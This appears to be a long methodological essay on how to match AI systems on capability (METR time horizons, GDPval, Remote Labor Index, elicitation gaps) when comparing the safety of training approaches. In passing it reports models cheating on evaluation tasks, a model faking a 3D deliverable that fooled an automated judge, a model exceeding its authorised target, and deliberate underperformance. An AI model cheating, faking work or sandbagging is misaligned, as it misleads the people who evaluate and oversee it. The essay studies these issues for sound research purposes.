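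A better remedy is to reduce the opportunities to cheat and test both systems again. METR believes that the wording of tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, and it revised or removed tasks that were easy to exploit when it prepared Time Horizon 1.1. Repaired tasks would also help with cheating that nobody detects. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and human reviewers then decide how to score them. A training approach that teaches a system to hide its cheating would defeat some of these checks. The undetected runs would count as successes, so the system would be matched with a stronger one, and its count of unsafe actions would be too low.

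### Unsafe acts per task and per hour

Matching on horizon doesn't determine how long the tasks in the safety test should be. Longer tasks give an agent more time to do something unsafe. If the chance of an unsafe act is 0.5% in each hour, the chance of at least one in a task of *n* hours is

1 − 0.995ⁿ.

This gives a risk per task of about 1.0% for a 2-hour task and 3.9% for an 8-hour task. The risk is almost four times as high for the longer task, even though the agent is no more inclined to misbehave in it.

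If the hourly rate of unsafe acts is constant, a buyer with eight hours of work to hand over faces the same combined risk, 3.9%, from four 2-hour tasks as from one 8-hour task. A researcher who tests each system on tasks near the limit of its ability and counts unsafe acts per task will make the more capable system look worse because its tasks are longer, even if it would do the buyer's work just as safely.

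A system can also look safer per task but less safe per hour. R2 takes 3.5 unsafe actions per 100 tasks and P3 takes 4.0. If R2's test tasks averaged one hour and P3's averaged two, R2 took 3.5 unsafe actions per 100 hours and P3 took 2.0. Giving both systems the same tasks avoids this problem only if they also spend similar amounts of time on them.

The researcher also has to specify whether these hours are the time a person would need for the task or the agent's running time. If an agent needs only two hours of running time for a task that takes a person eight, a risk of 0.5% per running hour comes to 1.0% for the task, instead of the 3.9% it would reach over eight hours. Human hours are better for comparing the harm done in completing a given amount of work, while running hours matter more to someone supervising the agent.

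The hourly rate of unsafe acts may change during a task. An agent may be more likely to break a rule when it is stuck, which often happens late in a hard task, or when it finally gets access to a live system. Researchers can check for this by recording when each unsafe act occurs. If most unsafe acts happen in the last quarter of long tasks, results from 2-hour tasks will understate the risk in 8-hour ones.

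### The limits of METR's tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, none longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of them. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both tasks a model passes and tasks it fails to estimate its horizon well. Claude Opus 4.6 was already solving some of the hardest tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives the 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours, which is far too wide to identify a single system to match it with. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite, so the suite can't support close matches between systems with horizons above 16 hours.

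With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. About 15% of the suite is public, and when METR left those tasks out, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5–10%. Nearly all of the drop came from Opus 4.6's high scores on a few machine-learning tasks that reward optimisation. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop reflects how noisy the estimates are. If one training approach produced systems that were especially good at optimisation, those few tasks could determine which systems they were matched with.

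Horizons calculated at different times aren't interchangeable either. Until March 2026, METR's fitting method included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, or a third of a doubling, and generally raised 80% horizons. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes predates the correction, so the method accounts for part of its low value. Changing the tasks can have a larger effect. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes on the original suite to 214 on the new one, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Both systems in a pair therefore need to be measured on the same tasks, with the same version of the analysis and comparable harnesses, because the harness also affects the score.

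Some well-known weaknesses of the method matter less for matching than for forecasting. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for relying on a small and biased sample of human testers. METR's March post found that the times are also noisy, with only about 80% of individual attempts falling within a factor of three of a task's true length. But two systems that pass the same tasks get the same horizon whatever times METR assigns. If the testers were all too slow, a researcher might wrongly report a two-hour horizon for both systems, but the systems would still be a fair match.

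Witkin's other main criticism, that the tasks are unrealistic, is more serious for a comparison of training approaches. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. As with benchmarks that a program can check, practice on similar problems may give an RL-heavy system a longer horizon than its ability on other tasks would suggest, which would make it look safer than it should. This could be why R2 has twice P2's horizon but does worse on paid work.

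Results from real projects suggest that the measured horizon depends heavily on the tasks used. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, on their own, 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours. METR's lowest figure for Sol, which OpenAI had released months earlier, was 11.3 hours. This fivefold gap is only a rough indication, because the fit uses just two points and OpenAI estimated the task lengths in its own way. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's benchmark greatly overstates the length of real research task that AI can manage. This would distort matching only if the overstatement differed between the two systems. It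 probably would for systems with different strengths, since OpenAI's success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models.

METR has since tried to address the shortage of long tasks and the lack of open-ended ones. It published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and others that require judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities nevertheless continued to improve exponentially.

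A researcher could use this division to test a match. If R2 and P3 tie on automatically scored tasks but P3 is clearly better on tasks that need judgement, the two-hour match has paired R2 with a more capable system, and some of the apparent safety difference between them may come from that capability gap.

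## Matching on economically relevant work

In the running example, the RL-heavy approach does worst when systems are matched on paid work, with 1.0 more unsafe actions per 100 tasks than the other approach. The argument for matching this way is that developers of both kinds of system compete to do useful work. A company that decides against an RL-heavy agent will probably give the job to another agent, so it needs to know whether the other agent is safer.

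The argument rests on a distinction in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). *Training competitiveness* is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use a training procedure without losing that lead. *Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) keeps the distinction but calls the first kind *implementation competitiveness*. Training compute captures part of what an approach costs its developer, while performance on paid work is a measure of performance competitiveness.

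Hubinger considered competitiveness alongside safety because a proposal to do nothing would be quite safe but wouldn't help anyone. A system too weak to do any job might likewise take very few unsafe actions, but nobody would use it in place of R2. Hubinger also expected competitiveness to depend on the work. Imitating human language seemed likely to be competitive for highly cognitive tasks, such as general decision-making, but not for fine motor control.

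### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares the work of AI systems with that of professionals. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 from each of 44 occupations, which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based on their own work. A typical task is to produce a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides, and the tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For the 220 public tasks, experts in the same occupation compare unlabelled human and AI deliverables and choose the better one. Two experts agree 71% of the time.

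The best system at launch, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports a top score of 74% by February 2026, from GPT-5.2 Pro, with 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. The two systems are 3 points apart if ties count as wins and 10 points apart if they don't. Since 10 points of win rate correspond to 1.0 unsafe action on the P ladder, a researcher has to decide how to treat ties before looking at the safety results.

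*Remote Labor Index* (RLI; Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 240 whole freelance projects, such as 3D product models, architectural plans and animated adverts. Most are past jobs from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects took people 28.9 hours on average and cost a mean of $633. Three evaluators decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

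At launch, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites much higher figures that Anthropic published in November: 41.3% for its own Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for its Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Opus 5.5 and Astra may not be as closely matched as their scores, which differ by half a percentage point, or about one project in 240. Sampling error alone gives a score of 21% a 95% margin of about 5 points either way, equivalent to 0.5 unsafe actions at the P ladder's slope.

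Fable 5.2 shows a weakness in the argument from competition. The other systems in Anthropic's comparison complete about half as many projects, so a buyer who rejected Fable 5.2 would have to choose a less capable system, at least among those compared. A researcher therefore has to choose between comparing Fable 5.2 with the systems buyers could use instead and comparing it with equally capable ones.

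### Why the two benchmarks can disagree

The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval, called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' work on the public tasks. CodingFleet's review of Fable 5 reproduces ratings from Anthropic's announcement of the model. The RLI scores for the same models come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

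| Model | GDPval-AA rating | RLI automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 1932 | 15.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 6.3% |

The order is the same, but the gaps are very different. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 42 points means the judge should prefer Fable 5's work to Opus 4.8's about 56% of the time. Many researchers would accept that as a match, but on the RLI, Fable 5 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8.

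One reason is that the benchmarks cover different work. GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the RLI is largely visual and audio projects. They also score work differently. A slightly better deliverable can win a GDPval comparison even if neither deliverable is good enough to use, but it doesn't raise the RLI's automation rate unless a client would accept it.

The scoring method can reverse the order of two models on the same benchmark. In the original RLI results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 2.1% of projects and ChatGPT agent completed 1.3%. Mazeika and colleagues also compared AI deliverables directly, giving credit for coming closer to completion, and on that measure ChatGPT agent scored 454 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 441. When nearly every project fails, the direct comparisons are a better basis for matching because they take into account how close the failed projects came to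 completion.

Models matched on another variable may also differ on paid work. Hinchcliffe reports Epoch Capabilities Index scores of about 174 for Fable 5.2 and 169 for GPT-6 Astra, with overlapping uncertainty intervals, yet their automation rates differ by a factor of two. Task horizon is no more reliable, since GDPval win rates fall as tasks take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the RLI stays flat or rises slightly.

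Newer systems may also do better on GDPval partly because of hindsight. Brand and Burnham estimate that about 5% of its tasks require work from the perspective of a time that has now passed, such as an analysis of energy markets in the first half of 2025. A system with web access can now look up what happened.

### How the weights determine the match

Every score for paid work is an average over different jobs, and the result depends on how much each job counts. Suppose an imitation-heavy system, P, succeeds on 60% of routine documents and 20% of long software projects, while an RL-heavy system, R, succeeds on 40% of each. If *w* is the weight on documents, P's score is

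60*w* + 20(1 − *w*) = 20 + 40*w*,

and R's is always 40. With equal weights they tie. If documents make up 75% of the work, P scores 50.

The last column below shows how the choice affects the safety difference, assuming that each point adds 0.1 unsafe actions, as on the P ladder. At 75%, R's proper match is an imitation-heavy system 10 points weaker than P. That system takes 1.0 fewer unsafe actions than P, so R looks 1.0 worse when compared with it instead of P.

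*Invented data*

| Weight on routine documents | P's score | R's score | Change in the safety difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30 | 40 | −1.0 |
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 50 | 40 | +1.0 |

GDPval has the same number of tasks for every occupation, so a simple average gives a small occupation as much weight as a large one. The weighting affects how models compare because they have different strengths. Patwardhan and colleagues found that GPT-5 did best when the deliverable was plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every other file type. Giving more weight to jobs that call for plain text would therefore favour GPT-5.

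In the original RLI results, whether Grok 4 or GPT-5 is more capable depends on whether each project or each dollar counts equally. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of projects (about five) and GPT-5 completed 1.7% (about four), but GPT-5's projects were worth $1,180 in total and Grok 4's only $858. Weighting by dollars also lets a few expensive projects dominate, because the median project cost $200 and some cost over $10,000.

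A buyer can use its own mix of work. For a general comparison, no mix is obviously right, so the researcher should match separately within each type of work. If the same training approach is safer for both documents and software, the choice of weights is unlikely to matter much. If one approach is safer for documents and the other for software, an average would hide this, as it did with the two halves of the benchmark.

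### Refusals and faked work

Safety behaviour can lower a system's score for paid work, which is a form of criterion contamination. Suppose an RL-heavy system refuses 10% of tasks and succeeds on half of the rest. It scores 0.9 × 50% = 45%, the same as a less capable system that accepts everything. At the P ladder's slope, losing those 5 points pairs it with a rival that takes 0.5 fewer unsafe actions than its match would have without the refusals, so its caution makes it look less safe.

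For a buyer, 45% is the right figure because refused work doesn't get done. A researcher who wants the difference at equal capability can treat refused tasks like cheating runs in a horizon test and match twice, once at 45%, assuming the system would have failed them all, and once at 55%, assuming it would have completed them all.

The same base model can also be released with different safeguards. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* explains that the two products share a base model, but that Mythos 5 drops some of Fable 5's restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. Fable 5 could therefore look much less capable than Mythos 5 on paid security work, despite having the same base model.

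Fable 5's safeguards can also pass a request to a weaker model. *Behold Mythos!* notes that Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 "with fallback to Claude Opus 4.8". A score obtained this way reflects both models. If the safeguards divert 10% of tasks to a model that succeeds on 40% of them, a system that would otherwise score 50% scores 49%. The fallback recovers most of the score that would be lost if those tasks failed, but the safety outcome then includes some of the weaker model's behaviour.

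Dishonest work can raise the score instead. In one RLI project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this. When the Center for AI Safety tried an automated judge, it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators passed 6.25%. For Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. If one approach produces more convincing fakes, automated judging will match its systems with more capable systems from other approaches.

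### Polish, tools, price and human help

Buyers pay for a finished product, and much of its quality can come from things other than the training approach. GPT-5's GDPval deliverables lost mainly because of formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. The prompt removed black squares that had appeared in over half of its PDFs and raised its win rate by 5 points. In the running example, that increase would change the safety difference by 0.5 without any change to the model.

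Tools can matter as much. Patwardhan and colleagues tested Claude through its own web app, to include its file-creation features, and gave OpenAI's models web search and a code interpreter. In one of the original RLI set-ups, agents made videos by calling Google's Veo 3. Brand and Burnham point out that the agents' scores therefore reflected Veo's weaknesses, such as poor text rendering. A comparison of training approaches should give both systems the same outside models or leave out projects that depend on them.

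The right budget for each model depends on the purpose of the comparison. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150 per project and other models $50, because Fable 5's higher prices would otherwise have stopped it before it finished many projects. This is reasonable for measuring what each model can do, but a buyer with $50 to spend would want the scores at $50. Speed can also rule out a system. O’Shei (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 averaged 45 minutes and $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's general index, so it can't compete with a faster model for work that a customer is waiting for.

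Systems can also take very different numbers of turns to do the same work. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra used 24 turns per GDPval task and Claude Fable 5.1 used 60. If both systems had the same risk of an unsafe action on every turn, Fable 5.1 would take about 2.5 times as many unsafe actions per task as Astra. The researcher should report the rate of unsafe actions per turn as well as per task and per hour.

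Human help affects how useful a given win rate is. Patwardhan and colleagues consider a professional who asks a model for a deliverable, reviews it and redoes the job if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

*M* + *V* + (1 − *q*)*H*,

where *M* is the model's working time, *V* the review time, *q* the win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. On average, *V* was 109 minutes and *H* was 404. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, but with review and rework the professional finished only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o worked 327 times as fast, and using it slowed the professional down.

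Ignoring the model's own time, the break-even win rate is 109 / 404, or about 27%. With these averages, a buyer would gain a little from P2, at 30%, and lose a little from R2, at 25%. A small gap in win rate can therefore determine whether a system is worth using. The calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes, which could outweigh the time saved.

Neither benchmark lets an agent ask its client a question. In real work, checking with the client before an irreversible step is often the safe thing to do. Systems trained to check will gain nothing from doing so in these tests, and may lose points if they stop to wait for an answer.

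### Measuring output in the field

Researchers could avoid artificial tasks by measuring what people produce with each system, such as accepted code, software releases or revenue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and counted commits, which are individual saved changes to a project. Autocomplete tools raised commits by 40%. The cumulative effect was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones.

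Much less of the increase in coding activity reached users. Commits rose 180%, while projects rose 50% and releases 30%. Across four app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total usage. They attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks, since people still have to decide what to build, review it and release it.

Output can therefore conceal large differences in capability. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. A standard production function with that elasticity is

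*Y* = (*aA*⁻³ + (1 − *a*)*L*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *Y* is releases, *A* is the work that AI speeds up, *L* is human effort, and all three equal 1 before AI. As a simplified illustration, take *A* = 2.8 (a rise of 180%) and keep *L* at 1. Setting *a* to 0.57 then gives *Y* = 1.30, matching the 30% rise in releases. Doubling *A* to 5.6 raises *Y* only to 1.32. Two systems that differ twofold in coding output would look almost equal on releases, and a researcher could easily match them by mistake.

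Commits are closer to what the system itself does, but they are easy to inflate because a tool can split one change into several commits. The number of commits per release also affects how the safety outcome looks. With 2.8 times the commits and 1.3 times the releases, each release contains on average about 2.2 times as many commits as before, so the risk per release would roughly double if the risk per commit stayed the same.

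Trends over time are another source of error. *So where are all the AI apps?* (2026) found that software packages created after ChatGPT appeared had about 13 releases in their first year, compared with 6 for packages from 2014. But the figure had already reached 10 in 2019, before modern AI coding tools existed. Comparing output before and after a system's release would therefore overstate the system's effect, because output was already growing.

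Revenue is even less suitable because it depends on prices, marketing and existing contracts. With any field measure, the people who choose one system may also be more skilled than those who choose another. A company could deal with this by randomly assigning the two systems to similar teams and giving the teams the same jobs. The standard for success must also be one that some systems can meet, because if every system fails, they all look equal. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees.

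### Harms that paid work doesn't track

Paid work is a good matching variable for harms that arise in doing the job, such as bad advice to a client. GDPval's graders recorded some of these harms. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing deliverables catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommendations to commit fraud. The win rate counts these failures the same as a slightly inferior report, so the researcher has to record severity separately.

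Many other harms have little to do with the work these benchmarks cover. A system can become better at making animated adverts without becoming better at breaking into networks or helping someone make a weapon. GDPval excludes tasks that need personal data, proprietary software or communication between people, and the RLI excludes teamwork. Two systems with equal scores may therefore differ in how well they could deceive a colleague or misuse private records.

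In the running example, the missing ability is long unattended work. R2 has a two-hour horizon, but its match on paid work has a horizon of about 42 minutes, which is 1.5 doublings shorter. At 1.0 unsafe action per doubling, that gap adds 1.5 to the safety difference and turns R2's advantage of 0.5 at equal horizon into a disadvantage of 1.0. If the harm comes from agents working alone for hours, matching on paid work makes the RL-heavy approach look less safe only because R2 has a longer horizon.

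## How unequal elicitation biases the match, and how to correct it

The running example has so far treated every score as the best its system could do, but real scores are often lower. A poor prompt, a tight budget or unsuitable tools can make a system fail tasks it could have completed, and this may lower scores more for one training approach than for the other. Matching on training compute avoids the problem, but the other three variables come from tests.

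Let *c* be a system's underlying capability, meaning what it could do under the best available elicitation, and let *g* be its elicitation gap. The measured score is

*m* = *c* − *g*.

Suppose a researcher matches an RL-heavy system, R, with an imitation-heavy system, P, on measured score. Then *c*ᵣ − *g*ᵣ = *c*ₚ − *g*ₚ, which rearranges to

*c*ᵣ − *c*ₚ = *g*ᵣ − *g*ₚ.

The two systems look equal but still differ in underlying capability, by the difference between their gaps. If each extra point of capability adds *s* unsafe actions per 100 tasks, the measured safety difference is

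*D*ₘ = *D* + *s* × (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₚ),

where *D* is the difference at equal underlying capability.

In the running example, R2 scores 65 on the benchmark and looks as safe as its imitation-heavy counterpart. Suppose R2 could have scored 70 with a better harness, while the P systems already scored as high as they could. R2's proper match is then P3, which takes 4.0 unsafe actions compared with R2's 3.5, so the true difference is −0.5. Because unsafe actions rise by 0.1 per benchmark point, underestimating R2's score by 5 points adds 0.5 to the measured difference, and the researcher reports zero.

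Equal gaps of any size cancel as long as the slope is constant. If every system scored 20 points below its ceiling, the match would still be right. A researcher therefore only needs to leave both systems equally far below their ceilings, and doesn't need to find the ceilings themselves. However, nobody observes *g* directly.

The bias changes sign if more capable systems are safer. With a slope of −0.1 per point, the same 5-point gap would turn a true −0.5 into −1.0, and poor elicitation would make the RL-heavy system look safer than it is. More capable systems may be safer on some outcomes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra never did. Capability may explain only part of that drop, because OpenAI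 built the test in response to an earlier incident and had a strong reason to train the behaviour away.

### Testing safety in the same configuration

The formula assumes that the safety test records each system's behaviour at full strength. But a weak harness can also change how often a system misbehaves, for example by making it fail early in its jobs. Let *λ* be 1 if a point lost to poor elicitation lowers unsafe actions as much as a real loss of capability would, and 0 if it doesn't lower them at all. When the researcher uses the same configuration for both tests, the bias becomes

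*s* × (1 − *λ*) × (*g*ᵣ − *g*ₚ).

The better harness raises R2's score from 65 to 70. If R2's unsafe actions also rise, from 3.5 to 4.0, *λ* is 1 and both harnesses give a difference of 0 (3.5 − 3.5 at 65 points and 4.0 − 4.0 at 70). If they stay at 3.5, *λ* is 0 and only the better harness gives the correct difference of −0.5. A researcher who combines the score from the better harness with the unsafe actions from the worse one gets −0.5 in both cases, which is wrong when *λ* is 1.

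Researchers should therefore run the capability test and the safety test with the same prompts, tools, memory handling, budget and number of attempts. Repeating the safety test in a second harness gives a rough estimate of *λ*.

There is a little evidence on the size of *λ*. A study by Gringras, cited in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026), tested six frontier models in four deployment configurations and found that the harness had small effects on measured safety when the evaluation format stayed the same. If capability itself affects those safety scores, *λ* is near zero for them, and using one configuration leaves most of the bias in place. Unsafe actions during long agent tasks may depend more on the harness. A better harness could also reduce accidents, for example by keeping the user's instructions in memory, in which case *λ* would be negative.

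### Why one approach may lose more than the other

Harness builders usually have a particular kind of system in mind. The official harness for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, is an example. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results to two features of this harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters.

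OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task and to continue from a summary when the history gets too long, which it calls compaction. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens by a factor of six. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but these are general settings that it also uses in its products. A system that does little private reasoning would lose much less under a harness that deletes that reasoning, so such a harness probably puts RL-heavy systems at a disadvantage.

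An imitation-heavy system such as a base model, which is trained only to continue text, may have learned an answer but not give it in the required form. A few worked examples in the prompt, or light fine-tuning, can often fix this. Most agent harnesses now need a model that follows instructions and calls tools correctly, so a base model may fail in them for reasons largely unrelated to its ability to solve the task.

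Token limits tend to hurt systems that reason at length, and refusals lower the scores of systems with stricter safety training. A system might also underperform on purpose, which would widen the gap between its measured and actual capability even in a well-designed test.

In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate how small losses can compound across nine features of a test set-up, including tools, reasoning and the harness. If each feature preserves 95% of a system's capability and the losses are independent, the system shows 63% of what it could do. At 90% each, it shows 39%. They point out that real losses aren't independent, because a good choice for one feature can make up for a bad choice for another.

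Readers can seldom correct published scores for unequal elicitation. In Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of academic evaluations, only 21.2% of full-text papers on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off. A researcher who matches systems using scores from different papers will often not know whether one system was tested without reasoning, its main ability.

### How large the gaps can be

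In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much models gain from more generous testing. It ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same simple harness. It raised token budgets well above the usual limits, replaced old text with summaries when the history grew long, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. It also calculated what would happen if ten separate attempts shared the budget of one long attempt.

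| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain from larger budget | Gain from repeated submissions | Gain from ten attempts sharing one budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 10.4 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 14.4 | 2.8 |
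| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 14.2 | 28.3 |

The gains are averages in percentage points, except HealthBench's budget gain, which is in points on its own scale. They overlap, so they don't add up to a total gap. The SWE-Bench Pro results show that elicitation can be incomplete even when a larger budget doesn't help. Almost doubling its already large usual budget produced no gain, but allowing resubmission added 14 points.

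For matching, the differences between models matter more than these averages, because a gain that every model shares cancels out. McFadyen and colleagues give the larger-budget gains as 11.7 ± 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 11.9 ± 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, so the variation was about as large as the average. If two systems' gaps differed by 11 points, the bias in the running example would be 1.1 unsafe actions, more than any of its four matched differences. The FrontierMath figure is especially rough because the test had only 12 problems, each worth 8.3 points.

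Some of the variation is related to the models' age. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while the newer ones generally kept improving at larger budgets. A small fixed budget would understate the newer models' capability more. If the RL-heavy systems in a comparison are the newer ones, such a budget would match them with less capable models, making them look less safe if unsafe actions rise with capability. This pattern doesn't appear on every benchmark. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the largest budget, and none improved much on HealthBench beyond its usual budget. On a set of hacking challenges, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

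Changing the harness can matter more than changing the budget. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares one model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
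|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. Going from low to maximum reasoning effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, so testers using different harnesses can reach opposite conclusions about whether reasoning effort matters. The Provider Adapter also cost less at maximum effort, at about $17,300 compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness.

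Comparing scores across the two harnesses is useless for matching, but it is an easy mistake to make. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that people widely compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, and says TNW's own coverage did the same. Astra scored 62.7% on that same harness. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, so anyone copying scores from it could repeat the mistake. Several models on the list now score above 97%, too close to the maximum for a useful match.

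Starace's study is a controlled comparison of five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as web research and reading files. In the ReAct harness, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. In the planner–actor–rater harness, it plans the work, carries out each part and reviews the progress in separate roles. In the third, it writes a full plan before using any tools.

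On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner–actor–rater harness. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only 6 points across the three harnesses, and Starace's figures imply that it scored about 76% with ReAct and 78% with planner–actor–rater. So GPT-5.5 led Opus by about 20 points with ReAct but trailed it by about 6 with planner–actor–rater, even though both models used the same harness in each comparison.

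That reversal depends on leaving out runs affected by a software fault in Anthropic's service. If those runs count as failures, Opus scores about 70% at best and stays behind GPT-5.5. ReAct also had different tools from the other two harnesses, so its results reflect both the tools and the way the agent organises its work. Starace turned reasoning off for every model, so those results are probably weak evidence of how RL-heavy reasoning systems perform in normal use.

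On the harder tasks, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured harness, although Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the harness. The gaps due to the harness may therefore not shrink as models improve. Rankings may be less affected, however. Starace cites work by Ndzomga on 33 harnesses in which scores shifted but the order of the models stayed stable. A stable order helps someone choose the best model, but matching also requires accurate distances between systems.

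### One attempt or many

The number of attempts also affects which system looks more capable. *Pass@k* is the share of problems that a system solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a system succeeds in *r* of *n* trial runs on a problem, the usual estimate for that problem is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *r*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* runs picked at random are all failures.

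*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) compared base models with versions of the same models trained with RL on problems whose answers a program can check. The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

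For example, suppose a base model can solve 90% of the problems, with a 5% chance of solving each of them on any one attempt. RL raises that chance to 60% but reduces the share of problems the model can solve to 80%. With one attempt, the base model scores 4.5% and the RL-trained model 48%. With *k* attempts, their scores are 90 × (1 − 0.95ᵏ) and 80 × (1 − 0.4ᵏ), and the base model scores higher once *k* reaches 43. A researcher would therefore treat the RL-trained model as far more capable when matching on one attempt, but as slightly less capable when matching on 100.

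More attempts also produce more lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems the models had solved. The base model reasoned validly at least once on 24 of 25 problems, and the RL-trained model on 23 of 25. They also gave both models the same prompt without worked examples, although base models often produce badly formatted or nonsensical replies without them. The base model's single-attempt score therefore probably understates its ability because of an elicitation gap, which more attempts partly close.

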